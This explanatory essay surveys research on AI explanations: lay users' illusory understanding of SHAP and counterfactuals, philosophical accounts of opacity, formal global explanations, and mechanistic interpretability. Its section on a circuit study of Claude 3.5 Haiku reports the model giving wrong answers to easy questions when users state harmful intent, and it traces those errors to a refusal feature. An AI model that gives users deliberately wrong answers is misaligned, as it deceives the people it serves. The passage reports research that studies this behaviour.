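Many people believe they understand how a bicycle works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP explanations. They asked non-technical participants to act as private lenders and showed them 16 loan requests. Each request included a predicted risk of default, with shading to show the SHAP score of each fact about the borrower. The predictions came from a random forest of 100 decision trees, which vote on each prediction. In both a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants thought less highly of their own understanding after the researchers tested it.

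Chromik and colleagues suggest that SHAP encourages the illusion because it combines interactions between features into one number per feature. A reader who knows which facts the model uses, and how they counted in a few cases, can easily feel that she knows how it decides. Rules A and B both give Amir three equal scores, yet those scores look like a complete account of the lender's rule.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports similar preliminary results. Participants overestimated how far they could generalise from SHAP explanations, and wrongly thought they knew enough to change a feature and get the outcome they wanted. They generalised much better from explanations of the algorithm's overall mechanism.

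But people can also misjudge how well they understand a global explanation. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed 49 lay participants predictions of heart disease. Some explanations gave only the rule that applied to the patient, and others listed every rule that leads to a high-risk prediction. Participants rated whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient, and marked the features they thought it used.

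| Explanation | Felt understanding (0 to 1) | Errors about features (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, simple tree | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| One rule, larger tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| All high-risk rules, simple tree | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| All high-risk rules, larger tree | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the global explanations, since readers had to pick out every feature in the tree instead of the few that applied to one patient. Still, participants made more than twice as many errors with the global explanations as with the local ones, and felt they understood both equally well. A developer who only asks users whether an explanation was clear would not notice these errors.

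### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) examined what people wrongly infer from explanations. They recruited 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw predictions of whether a patient had a high or low risk of a chronic disease, based on seven measurements such as glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). About half worked with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and the rest with a small decision tree. The researchers chose these simple models so that every explanation would be exactly right and any mistake would come from the reader.

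Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different patient and disease. The two global explanations were a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement and the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation. The two local explanations were a map of how a patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed, and a counterfactual, which is the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.

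After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first was about information in the explanation, and the second was about something related that the explanation left unspecified, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer". In one counterfactual, for example, a patient would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. Participants could infer that lowering only the BMI to 29 would not have been enough, because the counterfactual was the smallest change that worked. They could not infer that glucose and BMI were the two most influential measurements. Similarly, if the lender tells Dana that she would have got the loan with low debt, she cannot conclude that debt matters more than credit history, and in fact Rule A treats the two alike.

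| Explanation | Correct on given information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are derived from the coefficients of the study's regression. Choosing among the three answers at random would give the right one a third of the time, so participants did worse than chance on the unspecified information for three of the four explanations. They drew conclusions that the explanation did not support, often with confidence. When the explanation gave the information, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly. When it did not, those who answered wrongly were more confident, and the difference was significant for the bar chart and for the model itself.

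Participants found the map and the bar chart easiest to understand and also understood them best in the test, but these two explanations misled the most people. Xuan and colleagues suspect confirmation bias: people see a feature affect the prediction and assume it must be the most important one. The bar chart showed how much the model relied on BMI but not whether a higher BMI raised or lowered the predicted risk, and many participants made the separate mistake of assuming a direction. Participants were least satisfied with the amount of detail in the counterfactuals, which may be why more of them noticed that something was missing.

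The evidence that easier explanations mislead more is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The model was the hardest of the four to understand, yet on unspecified information it did not differ significantly from the map or the bar chart. The pattern therefore depends mostly on the counterfactuals. Some participants may also have used what they knew about diabetes. Someone who concludes from the bar chart that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk is misreading the chart but making a sensible guess about the model.

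Xuan and colleagues doubt that warnings would solve the problem, because any explanation leaves out far too much to list. They suggest combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual with a chart of feature importance, but did not test this.

### Recognising the model's mistakes

A loan officer who reads an explanation of a model's decision may care less about how the model works than about whether it is right in this case. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation cannot help her judge this unless she already knows something about loans.

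For a case *x*, *f*(*x*) is the true answer, such as whether the borrower will repay, and *g*(*x*) is the model's output. The task boundary separates the cases where *f* is yes from those where it is no, and the model boundary does the same for *g*. The model makes an error wherever *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ.

Explanation methods use only *g*, so an explanation can improve the officer's understanding of the model boundary. This is the first of the paper's two theorems. The second applies when she can already see *g*(*x*) and it is the best guess about *f*(*x*) that the model can provide. Anything else computed from *g* then adds no information about the true answer in this case. Nor does it help her judge whether the model is wrong, because with only two possible answers, knowing whether the model is wrong would reveal the true answer. Without knowledge of her own, she can do no better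 than accept the output.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of letters with sports, but cannot judge whether it should. The loan officer, by contrast, knows that an application number has no bearing on repayment, so a large score for it gives her a reason to doubt the output.

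The second theorem covers only a single case with a visible output. The alien could still use "basketball" to sort later articles that come without an output, and would beat random guessing if the model is usually right. The first theorem applies only to what a perfectly rational reader could learn, so it is compatible with all the experiments in which real people learned nothing.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment, which they present as supporting evidence and not as a direct test of the theorems. They showed 242 participants a person's age and education, along with an invented model's prediction and explanation, and asked them to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants agreed with the model 54% of the time. When the researchers relabelled age and education as "feature A" and "feature B", so that participants could not use what they knew about incomes,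 agreement rose to 71%.

Seventy participants believed that education affects income more than age does and that both raise it. They agreed with 91% of the predictions that fitted these beliefs when the explanation highlighted education, and with 84% of the same predictions when it highlighted age. The explanation influenced people by matching what they already believed, which helps them catch errors only if their beliefs are correct.

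### Would professionals do better?

Most of these participants were crowd workers who spent a few minutes on an artificial task. A doctor or loan officer who uses one model every day might learn far more from its explanations. The argument about the alien supports this objection, since professionals have the knowledge needed to spot an error from an explanation.

It is less clear that training stops people from over-interpreting explanations. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, participants with a background in science or technology scored higher on understanding the information given (2.74 out of 4, against 2.46 for the others), but their background did not significantly affect how well they recognised what was left unspecified. However, very few participants knew much about machine learning. Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even data scientists and machine learning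 engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model.

The best result for professionals comes from Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners, with about six years' experience on average, to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time. Those with a global explanation, which showed how much concepts such as stripes mattered across many zebra pictures, were right 65% of the time. Those who also got local scores for each picture were right 82% of the time.

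This result is weaker evidence for combining the two kinds of explanation than it looks, because no group saw only the local scores. We therefore cannot tell whether the global explanation contributed anything. Participants also saw the local scores for the same picture whose label they had to predict. A high score for stripes reveals much of the answer, which is why Arora and colleagues withheld explanations during their tests. On the 11 pictures that the classifier got wrong, the third group did only slightly better than the first (74% against 68%), and the difference was not significant. The experiment shows that professionals can use a picture's scores to guess the classifier's output for it, but not that they could predict the output for another picture without scores.

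Most of the experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations should offer under the European Union's data protection law, found local SHAP scores helpful to some degree. Their opinion does not establish how much the scores helped them understand, because people can overestimate their understanding, as the participants in Chromik's study did at first.

The simplicity of the tasks is partly a strength of the experiments, because explanations may be harder to interpret in practice. Xuan and colleagues gave people exact explanations of models with at most seven features, whereas a bank's staff may have to interpret approximate scores from a much larger model. To find out whether experience makes up for this added difficulty, researchers would need to let professionals work with a model in their own field for some months, then ask them to predict its outputs on new cases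 without explanations.

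## What would it take to know the decision logic of a whole model?

These participants rarely learned how a model decides in general from explanations of single decisions. A loan officer with complete access to the model is better placed, but how much she can learn from that access depends on the model. Suppose the lender could give her one of three systems. The short tree is Rule A written as a decision tree, with six branches and at most three questions per applicant. The long tree uses twelve criteria and has 4,096 branches, each with twelve questions. The network has ten million weights, all of which the lender has published.

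### Knowing every step

Much of the philosophical debate starts from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. As Beisbart (2021) recounts in *Opacity thought through*, Humphreys called simulations epistemically opaque in 2004 on the grounds that people cannot directly inspect and verify most of their steps. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys made the definition relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if she does not know all its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

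The short tree shows why the person and the time matter. It is opaque to Dana while the lender keeps it secret, but not once she has read it. The long tree is harder to classify because the definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant. The officer has twelve questions to read if only the applicant's own branch is relevant, but if all the branches are, she needs about 68 hours at one branch a minute and will have forgotten most of them by the end.

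Beisbart raises the same difficulty for simulations. If we divide a computation into a few large steps, a scientist can know them all, so the simulation is not opaque, but if we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. As a possible fix, he considers Durán and Formanek's definition, that a computation is opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand, but he finds it too narrow.

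At one multiplication per second, the officer would need about 116 days without sleep to check a single output of the network. A hundred people sharing the work would need a little over a day. They would know that the arithmetic behind Dana's refusal was correct, but little about how the network handles other cases. Humphreys defines opacity for a process, such as one run of a program, so someone can meet his standard for one decision without knowing the model's general logic.

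According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later described machine learning systems as having "representational opacity", which concerns the model's content as well as the steps of its computation. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition ranks the three systems in a plausible order, but it leaves open whether we must understand the outcomes one by one or all together.

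### The algorithm, the code and the run

The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that being able to follow a system's steps is the wrong test of whether we know its logic. Even a simple calculation runs too fast to watch, but we can inspect the log afterwards, so speed is not an obstacle. Following one path is not enough, because the only path we can follow might lead straight to an error message. Even someone who could check every step might not understand how the steps together produce the result.

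She distinguishes three forms of transparency, each of which can exist without the others:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Cosmologists lacked it when they used two standard software packages that contained coding errors, which came to light only when a research team compared the packages' results.
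- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

The officer has functional and structural transparency for the short tree, but she could still be wrong about why it refused somebody if a clerk had mistyped the application. Rudin gives the real example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

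Creel would say that the officer has some structural transparency into the network, because she can trace how each artificial neuron responds to an applicant. But the officer lacks functional transparency, because she does not know how the learned algorithm classifies applicants.

The officer might spend a week reading branches of the long tree without seeing a pattern, until a colleague tells her that the tree approves anyone who meets an odd number of the twelve criteria. This is Rule B with more criteria. A tree needs all 4,096 branches to express it, because the answer to the last question always decides the outcome. The officer now knows the algorithm, although the tree hasn't changed and no single branch shows the rule. This supports Creel's view that a person can follow every path and still miss the logic.

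Such a convenient summary is rare, because almost none of the possible rules can be stated in one short sentence. Twelve yes-or-no criteria allow about 10¹²³³ different rules, but there are fewer than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to fill a hundred characters with letters, spaces and a few punctuation marks. A trained model isn't a random pick from these rules, so it may be much more orderly than a typical one, but the officer can't assume this. If her tree had no summary shorter than itself, knowing its algorithm would mean knowing 4,096 separate cases, and it is unclear whether that would count as functional transparency.

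Even before her colleague's tip, the officer knew that the system was a tree with twelve questions per branch. But that description fits a whole family of trees, so she could not predict from it whom her own tree would approve. Creel makes a similar point about genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly mutates and recombines small programs and keeps the most successful ones. The final program can be so long and unintuitive that we know what class of algorithms it belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself.

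### Is opacity in the system or in the person?

The officer came to understand the long tree without the tree changing, so its opacity cannot be a property of the tree alone. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif observes that the literature sometimes treats opacity as a property of AI systems and sometimes as a relation between a system and someone trying to know it. He reads Humphreys as treating it as a relation. Individuals differ in what they know and want to find out, and humans as a species can process only so much information. Even essential opacity is therefore relative, and lasts only as long as people cannot realistically overcome those limits.

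Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, also treats opacity as a relation and asks who doesn't know how the system works. In *shallow* opacity, the person affected doesn't know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out. In *standard* opacity, the experts don't know either, and in *deep* opacity they cannot know. If the lender keeps the short tree secret, Dana faces shallow opacity. The network is a case of standard opacity.

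People often call a model opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart suggests they mean opaque to a human of average abilities, which seems right. This reading also explains why size matters so much on the relational view. A tree with 4,096 branches is hard for people to follow because they have limited time and memory, while a computer can search it in an instant.

What the person fails to know also matters. Greif draws on the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between *how*-opacity and *what*-opacity. How-opacity concerns how a network learns, meaning how training on data changes the function it computes. What-opacity concerns what it has learned, such as which patterns in the loan files make its predictions accurate. Greif's version contrasts how a model operates with what it represents.

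Someone can know how a model was trained without knowing what it learned, or the reverse. An engineer could know every detail of the network's training method and not know that it had learned to treat a recent change of address as a warning sign. The officer knows what the long tree learned, but not why training led to such an odd rule. She doesn't know why training produced the short tree either, although she can read all of it in a minute. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learns.

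### Understanding the whole, the parts or the training

Computer scientists, following Lipton, distinguish three kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can, in a reasonable time, go through every calculation needed to produce an output. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has *algorithmic transparency* if we understand how its training method behaves, as we do for linear models.

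Lipton points out that simulatability can mean being able to work through a single prediction or being able to take in the whole model. If a tree has an enormous number of short branches, the officer can easily follow it for one applicant but cannot take in all of it. Lipton therefore denies that trees, rule lists and linear models are inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

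Both trees are decomposable if their questions are in plain language, but the officer can't interpret the network's individual weights. Even parts that look intuitive can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. If vaccinated people are more often old or frail and the model has no information about age or health, it can associate vaccination with higher risk. The officer could then read the weight correctly but wrongly conclude that vaccination is dangerous.

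Later papers have changed the meaning of these terms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels as nested, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not hold for Lipton's original meaning, because a short tree is easy to simulate even if it came from a search method about which we can prove nothing. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, define algorithmic transparency as understanding the procedure by which the model generates its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise applies the term to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Taken literally, this would include the network with published weights. The same study limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, so it evidently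 does not treat the tree form alone as sufficient.

### Models that are interpretable from the start

The lender could use a model that people can understand instead of trying to understand a complicated one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that we should do this whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. She criticizes the common practice of training a second, simpler model to imitate a black box and calling it an explanation.

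Rudin argues that such a stand-in must sometimes be wrong, because if it always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90% of the time, the user cannot tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. It can also match the original's outputs while calculating them differently. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

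Rudin argues that, for data with meaningful features, it is a myth that black boxes are more accurate, though many people accept them for that reason. Three simple rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites research in which simple classifiers also performed competitively in credit scoring.

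Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong if it covers every statement about a model. For example, "No criterion is enough on its own" is exactly true of Rule A, although we can't reconstruct the rule from it. Her argument does work against stand-ins that are meant to reproduce every output. Páez accepts that these are not entirely faithful but thinks they can still provide understanding, as idealised models in science do despite being literally false. Which of them is right depends on the use. An approximate stand-in may give the officer a good general idea of the network, but it is little use to Dana if hers is the one case in ten it gets wrong.

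Another common reply to Rudin is that a simple form does not guarantee comprehension. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that deep trees, and linear models with hundreds of features and complex interactions, are not very interpretable. The long tree is an example. But Rudin says that no single definition of interpretability fits all fields, and that models for structured data should usually be sparse because people can handle only about seven things at once. She does not claim that every tree is interpretable, so the reply is a much stronger objection to a policy of "use a tree" than to her own three rules.

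A more serious problem is that a simple model may be easy to read because it leaves out part of the true relationship. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a test in which only age and body mass index should have affected the predictions. When the true relationship was curved, a linear model began to use irrelevant features to compensate for fitting only straight lines. This can happen even when the linear model is as accurate as a more complex ensemble of trees. The officer would understand such a model perfectly but have false beliefs about which facts matter.

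Understanding a model also doesn't ensure that people use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, varying how many features a model had and whether participants could see inside it, but keeping its predictions the same. Participants who saw inside a model with few features were better at simulating it, but no better at following it when doing so would have helped. Seeing inside the model also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process. A sparse model helps the officer know the rule, which was the aim here, but it may not help her notice the rule's mistakes.

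### Averages can hide the logic

If the lender keeps a complicated model, the officer can try to summarise its behaviour over all inputs. A popular summary is partial dependence, which shows how the average output changes as one feature varies. To calculate it for income, she sets every applicant's income to "steady", keeps their other answers unchanged, runs the model and averages the outputs. She then repeats this with every income set to "not steady".

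Debt and credit history can combine in four ways, which we again assume are equally common. With a steady income, Rule A approves applicants who meet at least one of the other two criteria. That covers three of the four combinations, so the approval rate is 3/4. Without a steady income, it approves only applicants who meet both other criteria, so the rate is 1/4. Partial dependence correctly shows that a steady income helps.

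With a steady income, Rule B approves applicants who meet both or neither of the other criteria, so the approval rate is 1/2. Without one, it approves those who meet exactly one of the others, so the rate is also 1/2. Changing income reverses the decision for every applicant under Rule B, but the line is flat because half of them gain from a steady income and half lose, so the effects cancel out. Under Rule A, the line is steep even though income changes the decision for only half of the applicants.

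Plotting two criteria together does not help, because Rule B approves half of the applicants for every combination of income and debt. The officer would have to vary all three criteria at once, which means filling in the whole table.

How much the officer learns from the plots depends on the rule. If she draws one line for each criterion, Rule A is the only one of the 256 rules that fits all three lines. Eight rules fit the three flat lines of Rule B, and six of these ignore one criterion. One of the six approves anyone who has either a steady income or low debt but not both, whatever their credit history. A flat line for credit history can therefore mean that it never matters or that it always does. If she knows that the rule is monotone, a flat line proves that the criterion has no effect, because there are no losses to cancel the gains.

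### Which features ever matter

Some researchers avoid averages and look for explanations with mathematical guarantees. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study several of these in a local and a global form. A set of features *S* is a *local sufficient reason* for a decision if the applicant's values for those features settle the output, whatever the other features are. For a model *f* and an applicant *x*, this means that

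*f*(*x* on *S*, *z* elsewhere) = *f*(*x*) for every possible applicant *z*.

Under Rule A, steady income and low debt together are sufficient for Amir's approval. A *global sufficient reason* is a set of features that is sufficient for every applicant *x*. Bassan and colleagues also define a *local contrastive reason*, a set of features that could alter the decision if changed. Under Rule A, either debt or credit history alone is a contrastive reason for Dana's refusal.

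They prove that any global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. If it shared none with one of them, we could change the decision without changing any feature in the sufficient set, which the definition of sufficiency rules out. The global sufficient reason is therefore a *hitting set*, a set that contains at least one member of each set on a list. The smallest hitting set for all the local contrastive reasons, across all inputs, is a smallest global sufficient reason.

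Their small example is the list {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}, {4, 5, 6}. No single number hits all three sets, but the pair {2, 4} does, as do {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6}. Bassan and colleagues also prove that each model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, which consists of every feature that can change some applicant's decision by itself. No actual model could produce a list with four smallest hitting sets, so the example can only illustrate what a hitting set is.

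In the lending example, changing either debt or credit history alone would change Dana's decision under Rule A, and changing income alone would change the decision for someone who has only low debt. Under Rule B, changing any one criterion would change the decision for everybody. Both rules therefore have the same global sufficient reason, made up of all three criteria. So do 216 other rules, since 218 of the 256 possible rules depend on all three. Amir's SHAP scores explained only his own approval, but they ruled out all but two rules. A global explanation can therefore reveal less about the general logic than a good local one, even though it covers every input.

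Bassan and colleagues also ask how much computation such explanations require. In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method is this fast for every model of the type unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. "Harder" tasks belong to a class that researchers believe is even more difficult.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
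|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest sufficient set for one decision | easy | hard | harder |
| Find the smallest sufficient set for the whole model | hard | easy | hard |
| Check whether a feature is redundant for one decision | hard | hard | harder |
| Check whether a feature is redundant for the whole model | hard | easy | hard |
| Check whether a feature is necessary for one decision | easy | easy | easy |
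| Check whether a feature is necessary for every decision | easy | easy | hard |

In a linear model, each feature's weight and value give its exact contribution to one decision, so we can pick out the features that determine it. This shortcut doesn't work for a global sufficient set, which has to determine the decision for every possible input.

For trees and networks, a smallest sufficient set is easier to find for the whole model than for a single decision, because the whole model has only one minimal set. A single decision can have exponentially many, and a computer may have to search through them to find a smallest one. For the whole model, it can start with all the features and try dropping them one at a time, keeping only those it needs, and it reaches the same set in any order. In a tree, it can test each set by comparing pairs of branches, and even the long tree has only about 8.4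 million pairs. In a network, each test is hard, but the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that some global explanations with guarantees can be computed efficiently even for neural networks, while their local counterparts remain hard even in highly simplified settings.

In these results, a model counts as interpretable if a computer can find the explanation efficiently. This measures technical explainability, not epistemic transparency. By this standard, the long tree is very interpretable globally, since a computer can quickly find its smallest sufficient set. But that set contains all twelve criteria, so the officer learns only that each of them sometimes matters.

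Other definitions preserve more of the rule. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) describes a global sufficient reason as a formula that guarantees a particular output for every input that satisfies it. "Steady income and low debt" guarantees approval under Rule A but not under Rule B, which refuses such applicants if they lack a long credit history. This formula and the other two pairs of criteria cover every approval under Rule A, so the officer could reconstruct the whole rule from three short formulas.

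For Rule B, each formula must specify all three criteria, so the full list repeats the four approved rows of the table. For the long tree, the list would have 2,048 formulas with twelve conditions each. Even if a computer printed them all correctly, the officer would still have to notice that every formula requires an odd number of criteria to be met.

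## How much of the logic of one large model can be read today?

The officer learns little from these formal methods about the network with ten million weights. But the lender has published every weight, so she can try to work out what the parts of the network do and how they combine. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. The original goal was to turn trained networks into something like readable source code, which would give her functional transparency in Creel's sense. Most of the research now concerns language models, the largest of which have trillions of weights.

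### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations depend on the input.

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs have in common. Suppose the strongest activations of one neuron in the lender's network all come from applicants who moved house recently. "Moved recently" may then be a feature, meaning a property that the network has learned to represent, whether or not it appears on the application form. A feature doesn't need its own neuron. If we treat the activations in a layer as the coordinates of a point, a feature can be any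 direction in that space, and it is present to the degree that the point lies in that direction.

A circuit consists of features and the weights that connect them, which together perform a recognisable part of the computation. In the lender's network, the features "moved recently" and "new employer" might both feed into a third feature, "unsettled applicant", which raises the predicted risk of default. Chris Olah's team at OpenAI proposed this view in 2020. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, they claimed that features are the basic units of a network, that circuits can be studied rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different models.

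A label based on strong activations is only a guess. The neuron might respond to youth instead, since young people move more often, or the network might compute the feature and never use it. Researchers therefore test the label by setting the activation to zero for applicants who have moved and running the rest of the network as usual. If the label is right and the network uses the feature, these applicants' predicted risk should fall, and the same change should not affect anyone else's. Researchers can also copy the activation from a mover's run into the run of someone who has not moved, which should raise that person's predicted risk.

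An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the part that researchers disable. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) list this self-repair among the obstacles to understanding a whole network.

### More features than neurons

Early on, researchers found many neurons that responded to things with no obvious connection, such as poetry and dice. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The most famous one, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

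*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) was the first full statement of what became the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This works if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

Suppose two neurons have to keep track of three facts about an applicant: a recent move, a past bankruptcy and a joint application. The network can assign them three directions at 120° to each other:

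(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2)

The activations are the sum of the directions for all the true facts. To read out a fact, the next layer measures how far the activations point in that fact's direction and treats negative results as zero.

| Facts that are true | Reading for move | Reading for bankruptcy | Reading for joint application |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| move and bankruptcy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
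| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one fact is true, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are true, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are true, they cancel out completely. If each fact is true of 1% of applicants, independently of the others, two or more coincide for only about three applicants in 10,000. The network can therefore represent a third feature with very little error. With more neurons, a network can represent far more features than it has neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

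These neurons are confusing to look at one at a time, since the activation of the first depends on all three facts. The mixture has no meaning, because the network would work just as well if all three directions were turned by the same angle, which would give each neuron a different mixture. If large networks are like this, we can learn almost nothing about their logic from a list of what each neuron responds to.

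Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. If two neurons represent only two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Researchers who accepted the hypothesis tried to recover the features before studying the network. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary of features. Rudin's objection to stand-ins applies here because the rewritten activations only approximate the originals. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that this error is going away. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, extensive superposition has also made large-scale structure much harder to find in language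 models than in vision models.

### A circuit for getting the answer wrong

Published circuits usually explain one narrow behaviour. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, gets easy questions wrong when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose. They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. The model answered every question correctly without the statement, but only 62 (48.1%) with it.

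The model might have misjudged the facts, or reasoned its way to a plan to mislead the user. Goel and colleagues traced the errors to the model's attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. When the model is about to answer, a head compares the query, a list of numbers from the current position, with the key, a similar list from each earlier position. The more closely a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's position.

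We can write the query as a sum of feature directions *q*ᵢ with strengths *a*ᵢ, and the key as a sum of feature directions *k*ⱼ with strengths *b*ⱼ. The score for the match is then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)

so every pair of features either raises the score or lowers it. Goel and colleagues found that a refusal feature in the query and harm-detection features in the keys form negative pairs, which lower the score of the correct option.

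An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the wrong option has a score of 0, and the features that normally find the right answer give the correct option a score of 4. The head divides its attention in proportion to *e* raised to the power of each score, so the correct option gets *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + 1), or 98%, of the attention. If the refusal and harm features subtract 5, the correct option's score falls to −1 and its share to 27%, so the head copies mostly from the wrong option.

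To test this account, Goel and colleagues steered the model against the single refusal feature, pushing its activations away from that feature's direction as it ran. Accuracy rose to 93% (120 questions) with the harmful statements still in place, so the model must have kept the information it needed to choose correctly.

This is good evidence that the refusal feature causes most of the errors, although Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. Nine errors remain, and the account doesn't cover how the model detects harm or how it arrives at the correct answers. Even if the officer understood this circuit perfectly, they would know very little about how the model answers other questions.

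### The claim that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, argues that researchers can read neurons directly and never needed to untangle them first. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the examples that had convinced researchers of superposition. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread those examples.

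One disputed example is the neuron for cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the dispute, Cammarata argues that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, it detects a single feature that researchers had labelled as two. This is easy to test, because the neuron should also respond to V shapes on other objects.

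Another is a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data but added later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had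 several. If networks used superposition when they had too few neurons, the neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated things instead.

Cammarata calls the result the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands. Participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues also felt they understood a model, until the researchers tested them. Cammarata's judgement is far better informed than theirs, but it would be more convincing if he had predicted the network's outputs on new pictures.

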